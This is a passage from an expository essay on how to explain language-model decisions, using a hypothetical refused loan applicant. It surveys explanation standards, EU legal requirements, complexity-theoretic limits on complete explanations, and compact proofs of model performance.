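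If K is empty, Clara's causal chain passes perfectly, because the chain and the model both give 1.4. But if the researcher removes the signal from her new job, the feature for unstable circumstances switches off in the chain and the lead falls to 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6, which changes the recommendation to "Approve". In the model, the postcode keeps the feature on and the lead stays at 1.4. The incompleteness is 2.0, which shows that the chain is missing something the researcher would not have noticed by only checking whether it gave the right answer.

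### Why "Refuse" and not "Approve"

Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) surveys research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. One of his main conclusions is that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, which he calls the foil, even if they don't mention the foil in their question. They also expect the explainer to select one or two causes from many, and to take account of what they already know.

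The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that a contrastive explanation has to cite a difference between what happened and the foil. For a language model, this rules out anything that raises the scores of both answers equally. Suppose the instruction to reply with a recommendation adds 3 to the scores of both "Refuse" and "Approve". "Refuse" still leads by 1.4, so the ratio of their probabilities does not change. The instruction helps explain why the model wrote "Refuse" instead of a poem, but not why it wrote "Refuse" instead of "Approve".

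A different foil can require a different explanation. Clara may have a friend, Dana, with the same income, debts and payment record, who has been in her job for years and lives in another part of town. The model recommends approving Dana's loan, because her lead is 1.5 − 2.1 = −0.6. If Clara asks why the model refused her and not Dana, the answer is her job and postcode, not her debts, which are the same as Dana's. The bank therefore needs to know which contrast Clara has in mind before it can choose a good explanation.

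An explanation meets a related standard, counterfactual support, if it correctly identifies a change that would have altered the answer. This is easy to test with a model by making the change, running the model again and comparing the answers. If Clara's debt payments are €700, which is 29% of her income, the debt feature switches off, the lead becomes 2.0 − 2.1 = −0.1, and "Approve" narrowly wins.

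This result depends on the software around the model as well as on the model itself. If the bank sampled the answer at random from the two probabilities, the lower debts would only reduce the chance of a refusal from 80% to about 48%, and it would be misleading to tell Clara that she would have been approved. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* points out that the field explains models, whereas people deal with whole systems, which may include sampling, other programs and several models working together. Clara's loan officer is also part of the process, and a perfect account of the model would not explain why the officer followed its advice.

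### Short enough to use, general enough to predict

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three ways to measure an explanation's simplicity: the number of things it mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest computer program that could generate it. Counting things is the easiest but can mislead, because "heavy debt burden" counts as one feature, and so would "heavy debt burden, or a surname from this list of 400". Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice of measure as an open problem, so researchers can't always agree on which of two explanations is simpler.

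Clara needs an explanation she can read and use. For researchers, brevity also guards against explanations that fit only because someone kept adding to them. Suppose another applicant, Emil, has heavy debts and a good payment record like Clara, lives in her postcode, and has been in his job for five years. The causal chain predicts approval, but the model rejects him. An analyst could add "except for Emil" to the chain, which would then fit every known case but be no better at predicting the next one.

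Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow the physicist David Deutsch's idea that good explanations are hard to vary. They express this with a score,

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

where accuracy is the probability that explanation E gives to the observed data. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would increase its score. A special exception for Emil makes the explanation longer for the sake of one case. Adding the postcode also makes it longer, but improves its accuracy for many applicants.

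Emil's application is also a test of predictive power, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call fruitfulness. They define it like accuracy, except that the data must be new to whoever wrote the explanation. Machine learning researchers likewise test models on examples that were not in the training data. The circuit for closing brackets that Gao and colleagues found did well by this standard, because it predicted previously unobserved mistakes on long lists.

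### How the four explanations compare

| Standard | Full arithmetic | Word ranking | Causal chain | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Full | Low: gives no steps | High for the steps it includes | Low: gives no steps |
| Completeness | Full | Misses the job and the postcode | Misses the postcode | Covers only the debts |
| Contrast with "Approve" | Poor: nothing stands out | Fair | Good | Good |
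| Counterfactual support | Only by recalculating | Correct for single deletions | Right about debts, wrong about the job | Correct for one change |
| Brevity | None | Good | Good | Best |
| Predicting new cases | Only by recalculating | Poor | Fair: wrong about Emil | Poor |

The full arithmetic meets the first two standards perfectly but is nearly worthless by the others. An engineer could answer any question about Clara's application by changing a number and repeating the calculation, but that would be running the model itself. An explanation helps little if people still have to run the model to find out what it will do.

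The ranking of words is flawed because it scores both the job and the postcode at 0, although removing both would lower the lead by 2.0 and change the recommendation. Other ranking methods would divide the credit differently, but they have their own problems.

The causal chain looks like the best compromise, and adding a clause about the postcode would repair it. But a real model might have thousands of small influences and backups, and including each one would make the explanation slightly more complete and slightly longer. The usual criteria for a circuit are that it matches the model's behaviour, leaves nothing out and includes nothing unnecessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that these cannot always be met together. Mathematicians have proved that, for some definitions, completeness and brevity conflict.

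An explanation that helps someone get a different decision may not help them challenge the first one. The counterfactual gives Clara the most useful advice, because she can pay off some of her debts and apply again. But it is incomplete, so she would never learn that her postcode counted against her, which might be her best reason to complain.

Nobody can settle these conflicts without knowing what the explanation is for. According to *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, the best explanation depends on the concepts its audience already has and on what they want to do with it. An engineer who wants to steer the model roughly may need less detail than a regulator who wants a guarantee about its behaviour. The paper quotes Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people can interpret a neural network only at a chosen scale of precision, and adds that they must also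 choose how to measure precision.

### Three correct answers to one question

Some explanations of the same decision differ because they describe different levels of the system. Each of Marr's three levels (the problem, the algorithm and the parts that carry it out) gives a different explanation of Clara's refusal.

At the level of the problem, which Marr called computational, the bank could say that the model predicts whether an applicant will miss payments, and that heavy debts are a sign that they will. Of the three explanations, this is closest to the justification Müller thinks an applicant wants.

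The causal chain is an explanation at the algorithmic level. Another model could solve the same problem by comparing Clara with similar customers it had memorized. The bank's explanation at the computational level would stay the same, but the causal chain would be false for that model.

At the implementational level, the explanation would describe how particular chips stored and multiplied the numbers. This would normally be irrelevant to her, unless a hardware fault had changed the result or the two scores had been so close that rounding determined which was higher.

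All three explanations can be correct at once, so none of them is the only real reason, and none can replace another. A bank that is asked about the algorithm and describes its purpose has not answered the question. The problem the model is solving may also be less obvious than it seems. Keller and Eisenmann observe that people tend to think they know what problem a language model is solving because they wrote its training objective, yet they fail to predict many of its abilities from that objective. The model in the example was trained to continue text, and the bank would have to find out whether it really estimates the risk of missed payments or imitates the tone of refusal letters.

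Marr's levels cannot reconcile incompatible explanations at the same level. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that studied networks trained on the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other, although both had seemed valid.

### What people ask of human decision-makers

If a loan officer had refused Clara without using a model, she would probably have accepted a sentence or two about her debts, and nobody would have asked for a record of the officer's brain activity. The officer's explanation would be brief and contrastive, but it might not be faithful, because people can be wrong about their own reasons.

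The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one experiment, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers suggested that position had mattered, almost all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible reason, as an observer would, rather than by recalling what influenced them.

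In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found a more striking effect, which they called choice blindness. They showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. In some trials, they used sleight of hand to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked participants why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by praising a detail, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

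In both experiments, the researchers made the real cause of the outcome something people would not expect. The results show that people can sincerely give false reasons, but not how often they do so at work. Nisbett and Wilson's own theory implies that reports will often be right when the true cause is also the plausible one. A loan officer who follows a written rule about debts can probably report it accurately, but one who is influenced by an applicant's accent may not be able to report that.

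John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, given how opaque human decisions are. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard can be justified, and that people sometimes need to know how an algorithm is designed, not only the reasons they would accept from a person.

There are good practical reasons to hold a model to a higher standard than a person. Loan officers have different prejudices, but a bank can use one model for every application, so a single flaw affects all its customers. People also spend their lives learning to predict how other people will behave, and this experience may not carry over to a language model. Finally, the higher standard is easier for a model to meet, because investigators can give it Clara's form again with a different postcode as often as they like,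 whereas a loan officer would remember the first version.

People rely on many decisions without a complete explanation, so completeness can't be a general condition for trusting a decision. But the evidence about human error doesn't justify accepting an unfaithful explanation from a machine. A false reason is a defect whether a person or a machine gives it, and a model's account of its own reasoning needs checking just as an officer's does.

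### What European law requires

European courts have decided a case much like Clara's. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good.

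The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought this required the firm to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the firm's account.

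In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system was. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

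Under this ruling, the full arithmetic would not satisfy the law, although it is the most faithful and complete of the four explanations. The counterfactual about Clara's debts might satisfy it, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not count that counterfactual as a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability, because they require a causal chain. The law, by contrast, aims to let people express their view and contest the decision.

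The counterfactual might still fall short, because the Court of Justice also said that people must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used. A sentence about debts would not tell Clara about her postcode. The words "actually applied" also rule out a persuasive explanation that does not match the computation. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not simply exempt trade secrets from the right of access.

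This right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The right may therefore apply to Clara even if a bank officer made the final decision.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act deals more directly with cases where a model advises a person. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* says that people are entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This applies if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The organization that uses the system must provide the explanation, so Clara would ask the bank, not the company that built the model. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess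 people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, did not postpone this right, set out in Article 86. But it did postpone the rules that classify systems as high-risk, which now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment. As the European Commission explained when it proposed the change in *Omnibus VII* (2025), Article 86 may already apply, but it has no practical effect while no system is legally high-risk.

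The amended Act covers high-risk systems that were in use before that date only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030. A private bank that introduced its model in 2026 and did not change the design could therefore remain outside the new rules. Clara would still have her rights under the GDPR if the decision counted as automated.

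### When one answer is not enough

The bank can answer most of what Clara might reasonably ask without explaining the whole model. It only needs to study her form and a few altered versions of it to tell her why the model wrote "Refuse" and not "Approve", or what change would have reversed the recommendation. A faithful account of the steps that led to her answer can leave out the parts of the model that had no influence on it. A complete account is harder to give because it must include backups, such as the postcode, that would have produced the same result if something else had failed. But it still only has to cover how the model handles her form.

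Predictive power requires more. An explanation that predicts Emil's result has to hold for at least one other applicant, and a bank that wants to predict all its results needs one that holds for every applicant it is likely to see. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value what they call co-explanation, the ability to account for several observations better together than separately:

co-explanation = log [P(all the observations together) / (P(first) × P(second) × …)]

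Suppose an explanation implies that the model will treat two applicants alike, but leaves open whether it will refuse or approve them. Each refusal then has a probability of 50%, and so does refusing both. If the cases were unrelated, the probability of refusing both would be only 25%. The explanation's score is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, log 2, which is positive. An explanation of a single answer always scores log 1, or 0, by this standard, because with one observation the two probabilities are the same.

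Questions about fairness often go beyond one answer too, even when one person raises them. If Clara suspects that her postcode counted against her, the obvious test is to change it and run the model again. The model will still recommend refusal, because her new job keeps the same feature active, and the bank might conclude that the postcode is harmless. The same test on Emil's form would change the answer to "Approve". An auditor who tried it on many applicants would discover that a postcode can lead to a refusal, without looking inside the model.

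Finding one such applicant is enough to prove that the postcode can affect a recommendation. Proving that it never does is much harder, because the claim covers every possible form. A form with 30 yes-or-no questions has about a billion possible combinations of answers, and a computer could perhaps try them all. That is impossible if applicants can write freely, so the bank would need an explanation of the model that rules out any effect of the postcode without testing every form.

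One method of this kind, called compact proofs, converts an explanation of a model into a mathematical guarantee about its performance. A better explanation allows a shorter proof and a stronger guarantee. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider it the most promising of the four approaches they assess, but nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees from it for much larger models.

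## Proofs that a complete explanation cannot be short

People who doubt that language models can ever be explained often start from their size. A model's weights fill an enormous file, and a person can hold only a little information in mind, so any explanation a person could understand must leave out most of the model. This argument was informal until 2026, when two researchers proved one version of it. Their proof limits how short a complete explanation of a whole model can be, but it places almost no limit on explanations of a single answer of ordinary length.

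### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

Yoshua Bengio expressed pessimism about interpreting neural networks in an October 2024 talk for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI. In the remarks that Xataka quotes, he expects researchers to find some interesting clues but does not give the fundamental reasons for his view.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) think it unpromising to explain a language model from its neurons upwards. They regard the model as a complex system, meaning one with a huge number of parts that affect one another through many weak, nonlinear connections. Similarly, meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour by adding up the contribution of every neuron. Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt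 that a model's reasoning consists of steps a person could grasp. A driver who chooses one parking space over the next often can't say why, because too many small influences went into the choice.

Their central argument is about compression. They think it unlikely that anyone could reduce the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, to less than a kilobyte, or about a paragraph. That would mean compressing it by a factor of at least a billion. If this were possible, they argue, engineers could probably have made the model itself far smaller. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, who said of pedestrian-recognition networks in 2018 that if simple rules could do the job, people would have solved the problem long ago.

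The AI Frontiers article also argues that compression is bad for safety, because a summary keeps the general pattern and drops the rare cases where no simple rule gives the right answer. Those are often the cases where a system does harm.

This is a persuasive argument that a paragraph can't explain a model, but an explanation could be as long as a textbook, with chapters that people consult separately. A network can also be much larger than its task requires, as the one that learned modular addition was, so a model's size doesn't determine how long its explanation must be. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour a "top-down" approach to explanation, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons.

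### Four conditions that cannot hold together

To turn the informal argument into a proof, someone has to measure how much information a model's abilities really require. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, do this with tools from information theory. They prove that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all of these conditions at once:

- The system works in a complex environment, where the right outputs don't follow from the inputs by any simple rule.
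- The system performs well.
- People can understand the explanation.
- The explanation is completely faithful to the system's behaviour.

Anyone who gives up one condition can easily meet the other three. In slides for a talk about the proof, Suzuki and Wang describe a chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI". One sentence explains it completely, but it performs badly. A program that repeats whatever the user types is just as easy to explain and performs perfectly, but only because its task is trivial. A company could offer the code and weights of a good chatbot as a complete explanation, but nobody would understand it. Existing explanation methods such as LIME give up complete faithfulness instead.

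An explanation is completely faithful, in the sense used here, if a fixed computer program can read it and calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision. This rules out arbitrary labels, such as a serial number for each model, because nobody could calculate these probabilities from them. The definition concerns outputs, not the steps that lead to them, but Suzuki and Wang point out that the proof also covers the steps if the network's internal numbers count as part of its output.

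These proofs rely on the fact that people can't understand an explanation that is too long, whatever it contains, rather than on a definition of what people can understand. A person reading at 238 words per minute, day and night, would take in about 4 billion bits a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, takes up 28 billion bits even at only 4 bits per parameter, so reading it would take about seven years. The record for memorizing digits of pi is 70,000, or about 233,000 bits.

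A long text can be easy to understand if it is repetitive, but then a short text can replace it. For example, one line of code can print "01" a million times.

### Measuring complexity and performance

Suzuki and Wang measure how complex a text is by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity because one short line of code can produce them. A million random digits have a high complexity because the shortest program that produces them usually has to include them all.

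The proof uses conditional Kolmogorov complexity, C(y | x), which is the length of the shortest program that produces the answer y given the question x. If the right answer is to repeat the question, C(y | x) is very small even when the question is long.

Suzuki and Wang measure performance by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the right answer. In the baseball example, the model gave "glove" a probability of 67%, so if "glove" is right, the perplexity is about 1.5. The base-2 logarithm of the perplexity, measured in bits, is about 0.58 here. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 100% scores 0 bits, and less accurate models score higher. Researchers often divide the number of bits by the number of tokens, but Suzuki and Wang use the total for the whole answer.

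With these measures, their main result for one question and answer is

−log₂ Q(y | x) + L + 2 log₂(L + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Q(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y, so the first term is the log perplexity. L is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to x. The term 2 log₂(L + 1) is small, and c is the same constant for every model, question and answer.

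Averaging both sides over the questions and right answers in the environment gives the general version. Apart from the small terms, the expected log perplexity plus the expected length of the explanation must be at least the expected complexity of the right answers. So if the right answers are complex, either the model performs badly or the explanation is long.

### An example with random digits

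Suppose a company has a recovery code of 1,000 random digits, and employees can ask a model for it. Each digit carries log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits, so the code takes 3,322 bits to write down.

It is almost certainly impossible to shorten the code. There are fewer than 2^n programs shorter than n bits, and each produces at most one text. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 codes can therefore have a program more than 10 bits shorter than the code itself. Three models might respond to the request as follows, ignoring the constant c:

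| Model | Probability of the right code | Log perplexity | Shortest possible explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows all the digits | 1 | 0 bits | About 3,300 bits |
| Knows the first 500 and guesses the rest | 1 in 10^500 | 1,661 bits | About 1,640 bits |
| Guesses every digit | 1 in 10^1000 | 3,322 bits | No minimum |

"Every digit is equally likely" completely explains the last model. An explanation of the first model has to contain the code in some form, because otherwise nobody could use it to calculate that this code has probability 1 and all others have probability 0.

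### Why the inequality holds

The proof turns an explanation into a way of writing down the answer. Suppose the possible answers lie side by side on a line from 0 to 1, each in an interval as wide as its probability. Someone who knows the probabilities can identify an answer by giving a point inside its interval. The narrower the interval, the more binary digits this takes. With Shannon–Fano–Elias coding, an answer never takes more than its log perplexity plus 4 bits.

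One program can contain decoding software, the explanation and the digits that identify the answer. The software uses the explanation to calculate the model's probabilities, lays out the line and finds the answer at the given point.

Since this program produces y from x, it can't be shorter than C(y | x), the length of the shortest program that does so. This program's length is the sum of the explanation's length, the log perplexity, a fixed amount for the software, and a few bits to mark where the explanation ends. Rearranging gives the inequality.

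Suzuki and Wang needed a measure of the environment's complexity other than entropy, the more familiar one. Entropy is the average log perplexity of a model that knows the true probabilities exactly. No model can have a lower average, so an inequality based on entropy would hold even for an explanation of length zero. The proof rules out short explanations only when the right answers are both complex and predictable. The recovery code is an extreme case, with an entropy of 0 for a model that knows it and a complexity of about 3,322 bits.

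They also show that a complicated world doesn't always require a complicated model. The true probabilities may differ from simple ones in ways that take a very long program to describe but hardly ever affect a prediction. A simple model with a short explanation could then predict almost perfectly.

### How long the explanation must be

A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so the complexity of an answer can't be much greater than its length. If a model chooses from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token takes about 16.6 bits to write down, and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 16,600. An explanation of 16,600 bits would contain roughly 2,400 characters, or a little over 400 words. The inequality therefore can't require an explanation as long as the answer.

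The real requirement would be lower, because a program can use the patterns in ordinary text to shorten it. The log perplexity also accounts for some of the complexity, since even a good model cannot predict every next word with certainty. An average log perplexity of 3 bits per token would account for 3,000 of the 16,600 bits.

The constant c weakens the requirement further because it allows for the length of the program that interprets explanations. If the explanations are in English, this program has to process English and contain a good deal of knowledge about the world. Once the program is longer than about 2 kilobytes, c exceeds the complexity of a 1,000-token answer, and the inequality no longer constrains the explanation.

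For longer outputs, the complexity can grow while c stays the same. Suzuki and Wang include image generators, and an uncompressed picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes up about 25 million bits. A language model with 32 layers that keeps 4,096 16-bit numbers per token in each layer would produce about 2.1 billion bits of these internal numbers during a 1,000-token answer. The prompt and the answer determine the internal numbers, so including them doesn't increase the log perplexity, and any complexity they add has to go into the explanation.

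A complete explanation could take half a year to read. But the proof only shows that nobody can record billions of unrelated digits in a few words. A researcher who explains an answer through features and circuits leaves out most of those digits on purpose.

The result matters more for whole-model explanations, which have to cover many answers at once. Suppose a model knows the birth dates of a million people born in the same century. A century has about 36,500 days, so each date carries about 15 bits. If the dates follow no pattern, the full list has a complexity of about 15 million bits. A completely faithful explanation would need about 2.2 million characters for birth dates alone. It would take 27 hours to read and contain about 65 times as much information as the digits memorized in the record for reciting pi.

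A language model contains many arbitrary facts like these, as Lillicrap and Kording observed when they doubted that such networks could be compressed. No tool could make a complete list of unrelated facts short, so this is a fundamental barrier. But most people who want to understand the model don't want the list. If it were true, "It stores birth dates and looks them up by name" would be a useful explanation, even though it contains no dates.

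The barrier is also lower when someone asks about only one of the dates, because that answer has a complexity of about 15 bits. In Clara's case, the model's choice between "Refuse" and "Approve" carries at most 1 bit, so the inequality doesn't prevent a short explanation of why the bank's model refused her.

### What the proof leaves open

Nobody can calculate how complex the environment of a real language model is, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a text. Suzuki and Wang accept that their measure has little hope of being computable in practice. They believe the complexity is high, because programs could not generate text well enough until large language models arrived. They acknowledge that only experience can support this hypothesis. People failed to find a short program, but one may still exist.

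Their measure also ignores how long a program takes to run. A model's training code may be only a few pages long. For a reader who already has the training data, the code and the random seed could be a short and completely faithful explanation, since running the code would produce exactly the same model, but they would hardly help anyone understand it. Suzuki and Wang don't claim that every short explanation is understandable, and they suggest that later work should account for running time.

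In most applications, they recommend giving up complete faithfulness. Nobody can simplify the world to suit the explanation, and few users would accept a much worse model or an explanation they couldn't understand. Researchers should explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. Where weaker performance is acceptable, an organization could use a simpler model that people can explain completely. Governments and companies should write their rules on the assumption that explanations will always be incomplete.

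The proof does not show how much faithfulness people have to give up, and Suzuki and Wang leave limits for partly faithful explanations to later work. Giving up a little faithfulness might make an explanation much shorter, as it did with the addition network. The Complexity Gap Theorem, a 2025 result, has the same limitation. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (Cheng, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that any explanation significantly simpler than a model must fail on some inputs. An explanation that failed on one input in a million would be consistent with the theorem and could still be very useful.

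### Whether a full explanation would be an expert system

Cheng draws a stronger conclusion from the history of AI. In the 1980s, many engineers built expert systems, which are programs that follow if-then rules. They interviewed specialists and wrote down what they knew as rules for a computer. Expert systems succeeded in some narrow fields but failed as a general approach to AI. Cheng uses this failure in a proof by contradiction:

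1. Suppose that someone can fully explain a language model.
2. A full explanation is a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on all inputs.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. History has shown that expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. The rules therefore can't cover everything the model can do, which contradicts the assumption.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable abilities are precisely the ones that nobody can fully capture in readable rules.

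The argument fails because "expert system" changes its meaning between steps 3 and 4. In step 3 it means any readable set of rules, including those nobody has written yet, but in step 4 it means only the systems that people managed to build. Before 1997, no chess program had beaten a reigning world champion in a match, but that didn't prove that no program could. Deep Blue did so that year, and its engineers could read its program.

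The old systems also failed for a specific reason that need not apply to explanations of networks. Engineers who relied on interviews could collect only what specialists were able to put into words, which isn't everything they know. Cheng quotes the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we know more than we can tell". Interpretability researchers study the network itself, as Nanda and colleagues did with the addition network, so they may find rules that no specialist could have told them.

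Cheng anticipates part of this objection and argues that no number of rules would be enough because the difficulty is structural. Cheng's example is Cook Ding, a butcher in the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic about 2,300 years old. The best angle for his wrist depends on the width of the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force and angle of the previous cut. Cheng believes that separate rules can't capture variables that continuously affect one another.

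But equations often describe such relationships. Newton's law of gravitation fits on one line and describes planets that all pull on each other at once. Cheng regards formulas as another discrete tool that can only approximate a continuous reality. This may be true of a butcher's hand, but a language model runs on digital computers, so its code and weights are already an exact, discrete description. They are too long for anyone to read, so the difficulty is again length, which Cheng had hoped to get beyond.

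Even a sound version of the argument would not support Cheng's conclusion, because a readable set of rules could cover most of what makes a model valuable without covering everything it can do. Cheng thinks interpretability research should aim to narrow the most dangerous blind spots instead of pursuing a complete explanation.

Some researchers think a model can be both powerful and interpretable. Chicago Booth's *Can We Break Open AI's Black Box* quotes Bryon Aragam, who believes engineers can build the biggest and deepest network and still have "interpretability baked in from the beginning". OpenAI's sparse transformers lend his view some support, though they needed far more computing power than ordinary models of similar ability.

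### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Without complete faithfulness, we can still ask for a guarantee that covers every input, such as that a model is right at least 95% of the time. This doesn't require knowing the exact probability of each answer. Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues sought such guarantees in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They trained small transformers to find the largest number in a list and used explanations of the models to prove how accurate the models were.

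There are 64^4, or 16,777,216, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. The most direct way to prove the model's exact accuracy is to run the model on all of them. This requires no understanding of how the model works, but it soon becomes impractical as the lists get longer. Lists of 20 numbers would require about 10^36 runs.

The models used a fairly simple method. They gave more attention to larger numbers, then copied the number with the most attention into their answer. They could therefore make mistakes when smaller numbers drew too much attention away from the largest. Understanding this shortened the proof, because the researchers could concentrate on the worst cases, which are lists made up of the largest number, the last number and one competitor. There are at most 64^3, or 262,144, ways to choose these three numbers, 64 times fewer than the number of possible lists.

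Gross and colleagues created 102 computer-assisted proof strategies and tested their approach on 151 trained models, with lists of four different lengths. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. Researchers can therefore score an explanation by how much it shortens the proof and how much accuracy it guarantees, without asking people whether they find it convincing.

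The shortest proofs gave weaker guarantees, partly because the models contained small effects with no apparent pattern. A short proof can't check every one of these effects, so it has to allow for the worst case. Suppose 100 effects each raise or lower a score by 0.1. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel out and typically change the score by about 1. A proof that doesn't establish their directions must allow for a change of 10. Such allowances can build up from one step of the computation to the next until the guarantee is worthless. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key challenge for the method.

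In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues extended the approach to the feed-forward neurons in other small networks, which add numbers by the Pizza method. They found that the neurons together estimate the area under a curve, with each neuron contributing one thin rectangle. They aimed to bound what this part of the network does without testing it on every pair of numbers.

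In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. A proof based on their explanation of how the networks work ran three times faster than testing every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They could not get a useful guarantee from the explanations in earlier studies alone.

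Each of these networks does a task that can be defined in one sentence, so the researchers knew exactly what to prove. To prove that a chatbot gives good answers, someone would first need a mathematical definition of a good answer.

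## How hard explanations are to find, and whether they are unique

Suzuki and Wang's proof concerns how long an explanation has to be. Even if a short explanation exists, it may be very hard to find, and a different explanation may pass the same tests. Some critics think a theorem about computer programs, proved more than 70 years ago, makes the search hopeless.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, such as ever outputting "Refuse". The proof covers every property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

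The reasoning builds on Alan Turing's earlier proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program outputs "Refuse". To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then outputs "Refuse". The new program outputs "Refuse" only if P stops, so the checker could be used to tell whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the checker can't exist.

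Critics of interpretability argue that no amount of work on features and circuits could guarantee a complete account of what a language model will do, because large networks can in principle carry out any algorithm.

Rice's theorem rules out only a procedure that works for every program. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program whose only instruction is to print "Approve" never prints "Refuse". The theorem also depends on programs being able to run forever with unlimited memory. A language model with fixed weights does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each token and accepts prompts only up to a certain length, so someone could in principle write out its behaviour as a finite table with one row per prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. Nobody could ever fill in that table, but checking it row by row is a procedure that would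 eventually finish, so the theorem does not rule out such a procedure for language models.

This remains true even if the model writes without end. Suppose it always picks the most probable token and its input is only the last 1,000 tokens of text. Those last 1,000 tokens must eventually match an earlier stretch of 1,000, and from then on the text repeats. A checker could stop once it finds the repetition.

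Rice's theorem becomes relevant if a model can store notes in an unlimited external memory and read them back, because no general method could predict what every such system will eventually do. Real computers have limited memory, so even this case is an idealization. The theorem is also about predicting behaviour, whereas someone who asks why a model gave an answer is asking about a computation that has already finished. The theorem therefore does not prevent us from explaining a language model's answers, and the remaining obstacle is the size of the table.

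### Searching for the smallest circuit

The number of candidate circuits doubles with every neuron added to a network. A computer that tests a million candidates per second could check all 1,024 candidate circuits in a 10-neuron network in about a thousandth of a second. It would need 13 days for 40 neurons and about 36,500 years for 60.

A cleverer method might not have to test every candidate. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, studied whether such a method exists for multilayer perceptrons, which are networks made entirely of feed-forward neurons like those in a transformer. They examined two questions:

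- Given a network, one input and a size limit, is there a circuit within the limit that gives the same output as the whole network on that input?
- Is there a circuit within the limit that gives the same output on every possible input?

These two questions correspond to explaining a single answer and explaining the whole model. Adolfi and colleagues proved that both are NP-hard, so a fast method for either one would also provide fast methods for thousands of problems in scheduling, routing and logic, for which nobody has found one in decades of trying. A method is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but they have not proved it, so the conclusion that neither question has a fast method depends on that conjecture.

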